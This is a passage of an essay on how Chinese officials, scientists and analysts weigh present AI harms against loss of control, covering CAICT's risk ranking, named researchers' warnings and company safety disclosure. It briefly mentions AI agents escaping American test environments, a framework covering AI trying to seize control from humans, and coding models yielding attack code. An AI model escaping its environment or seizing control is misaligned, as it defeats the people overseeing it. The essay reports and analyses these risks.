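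A list of risks does not show which ones come first. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, proposed a ranking in November 2025. AI Safety in China, a newsletter published by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, explains the method. CAICT weighs how severe a harm is, how likely it is and how mature the technology is:

- Severe and likely harms that current systems already cause get high priority.
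- Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority, because they are likely but less severe.
- Loss of control over artificial general intelligence gets medium-to-low priority, because it would be very severe but is unlikely soon.

CAICT followed the same order in its testing. It assessed 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), and found that non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

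CAICT puts present harms first, as the distraction argument recommends, but it bases this ranking on estimated probabilities. It does not accuse anyone of spreading fear, and it wants long-term monitoring of loss of control. The ranking would change if the probabilities changed, and agents escaped from American test environments about eight months after CAICT published it. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT had extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks by early 2026.

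### Scientists who warn about present and future dangers

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, warned about present harms before ChatGPT was released. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that he called the defects of current AI "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern", and pointed to algorithmic bias and deepfakes. In a 2022 speech in Wuzhen, he said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines came close to human intelligence, but had "already lost control" while the machines were still rudimentary. He considered deepfake fraud a serious risk and dismissed the idea that people might misuse AI to make weapons.

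Zhang's argument parallels only one part of the Western argument, the claim that AI is already causing harm. He argues from computer science that neural networks are fragile, hard to explain and hard to control. He did not say that talk of extinction conceals these problems, and he has also warned that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security technology, so the objection that a warning is suspect when the person giving it profits from it would also apply to his warnings about deepfakes.

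The philosopher Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences discussed both near-term and existential dangers in one essay, also years before ChatGPT. In *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, Ding lists Zhao's four near-term worries as a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, the alienation of people from one another, and AI weapons. Zhao then treats superintelligence as an existential risk and sets conditions for making it safe. Energy must be plentiful enough that humans and machines need not compete for it, and a system that tries to rewrite its own programming should destroy itself. Zhao also wants a new world political order based on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven".

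Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the pause letter in 2023. He had written about a machine "superbrain" in 2015, with more hope than fear, and in 2021 he and Gao Wen, another leading computer scientist, co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence. Sheehan quotes its warning that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

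Logogram reports that Huang distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, from gradual ones, such as pollution from chemical fertiliser. He counts the spread of poor machine-written text as a gradual danger. Huang has since argued for strengthening defences instead of weakening AI, though his academy has produced little safety research.

Two senior Tsinghua scholars, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy expert Xue Lan, joined Hinton and Bengio in their October 2023 call for more spending on safety. Xue later appeared with Zeng Yi, who had signed the extinction statement, on a panel that US Senator Bernie Sanders convened on 29 April 2026 (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), published by Xue's own Institute for AI International Governance, summarises the speakers'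 view that uncontrollable AI is plausible and "not a distant science-fiction scenario".

Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a transcript in which Sanders asked whether scientists who warn of extinction were exaggerating. Zeng replied that nobody has a proven way to keep superintelligence safe, then complained that companies want people to believe current AI really understands them. Emily Bender makes the same complaint about understanding, but uses it to dismiss extinction as fantasy. Zeng thinks this false belief could itself lead to catastrophe, because people will trust AI systems without knowing how the systems might hurt them.

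Xue said that international efforts on AI risk were fragmented and not effective enough, and blamed geopolitics, the speed of AI development and uncertainty about the risks. When Sanders asked about children, Xue talked about harmful information and fake news online. Zeng added that ten Chinese ministries had just issued joint rules on humanlike AI services. Neither suggested that work on one kind of danger detracted from work on the other.

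Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed turning concern about extinction into law. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou wants China's cabinet, the State Council, to have the power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou wants a general AI law first, which would also stop public and private bodies from using AI to extend their power improperly. He admits that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs such a law.

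### Political control or growing concern

Analysts disagree about what these statements mean. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a "surprising consensus" on safeguards between leading Chinese and American developers. Colville of the China Media Project replied that ten of the 17 had also helped with the standard that puts core socialist values first. Colville thought the companies probably understood "safety" as something the party leads, with political security as the top priority.

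The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Sheehan and Singer also think that control over political content has driven China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and they don't expect that to change. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) noted that the first TC260 framework covers AI trying to seize control from humans. They disagree about how much the non-binding documents matter. Carnegie's researchers treat these as early signs of future rules, while Colville thinks the existing rules show what the party really wants.

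Carnegie's reading has gained support since then. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents that name "operational loss of control" as a risk and leave final decisions with users, The Straits Times reported. In July Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" (失控) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Arcesati told DigiChina this was Xi's first known use of the term for AI specifically. But an essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal suggests a broad idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power, so Xi may not have meant quite what Western safety researchers mean.

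Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests the change came because Chinese models are now close to the best, so China needs to show foreign governments that it takes the risks seriously. While Chinese models lagged behind, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Lu leaves open whether officials will act on their words. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects them to, with more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. However, Xi also reaffirmed his support for open-source AI.

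Company practice is better evidence for Colville's side. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch, as China Economic Review (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*. The companies may have run tests in private. But while they must satisfy the CAC on content before they can legally launch a model in China, they evidently feel little pressure to publish anything about other dangers. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, also thinks that Chinese developers worry more about breaking content rules than about distant catastrophes, and that the people working on extreme risk have far less influence than the security and industrial ministries.

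Chinese research on frontier AI safety has grown faster than disclosure. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the subject. Its count was about 36 for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia AI published the 2026 edition of its report on 14 July, days before Xi's speech. It also monitors models, and in May it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

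Western critics have little role in either explanation. In Colville's reading, officials put the present first because political content threatens the party now, while in Carnegie's they are adding extreme risks to a list that already included discrimination and job losses. Sheehan mentions the distraction argument as a view held in AI policy circles around the world, but names no Chinese supporter of it.

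One official reaction does sound like the critics. Lee notes that in September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed Dario Amodei's proposal for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had used the same word about the pause letter. But the government was rejecting an American plan that would have kept China behind, and its own regulators share at least some of the fear. That same month, TC260 warned that AI's progress might exceed people's ability to foresee and control it.

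### What people can say in public

Chinese experts seldom contradict the party openly, and some repeat messages officials have given them. Logogram argues that they have considerable freedom until the leadership settles its view, so what they say before then is some guide to what they think. Most of the statements it collects were speeches and articles in Chinese for Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to fool foreigners. Some experts may also talk about extreme risk because it places them among the world's far-sighted scientists.

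By this reasoning, the date of a statement matters a great deal. Huang and Gao's 2021 paper is good evidence of real concern, because no leader had yet asked anyone to worry about runaway AI. A professor who warns of loss of control after Xi's speech may simply be following the leadership. The same test applies to statements about present harms. An official who denounces deepfaked rumours is repeating policy, but Zhang Bo's worry about biased algorithms went beyond what political loyalty required.

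Chinese experts who never mention surveillance by their own state may approve of it, consider it outside their field, or think it unwise to discuss. The lack of a Chinese critic like Timnit Gebru among official advisers is therefore poor evidence that nobody in China shares her concerns.

### Opinion surveys

Anonymous surveys could reveal more than public statements, because respondents have less to lose by being candid. But it is hard to find figures that settle whether Chinese respondents see present harms and extinction as competing concerns. The 2024 comparison of China and Germany doesn't settle this, because someone can consider fraud and superintelligence equally risky without thinking that either distracts from the other.

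A better survey would give some respondents a warning about extinction to read, then ask all respondents to divide a fixed budget between preventing deepfake fraud and preventing loss of control. It would also have to avoid the word *anquan*, which respondents might interpret differently. If asked whether the government should do more for AI *anquan*, one might think of fraud and another of loss of control, and both would say yes.
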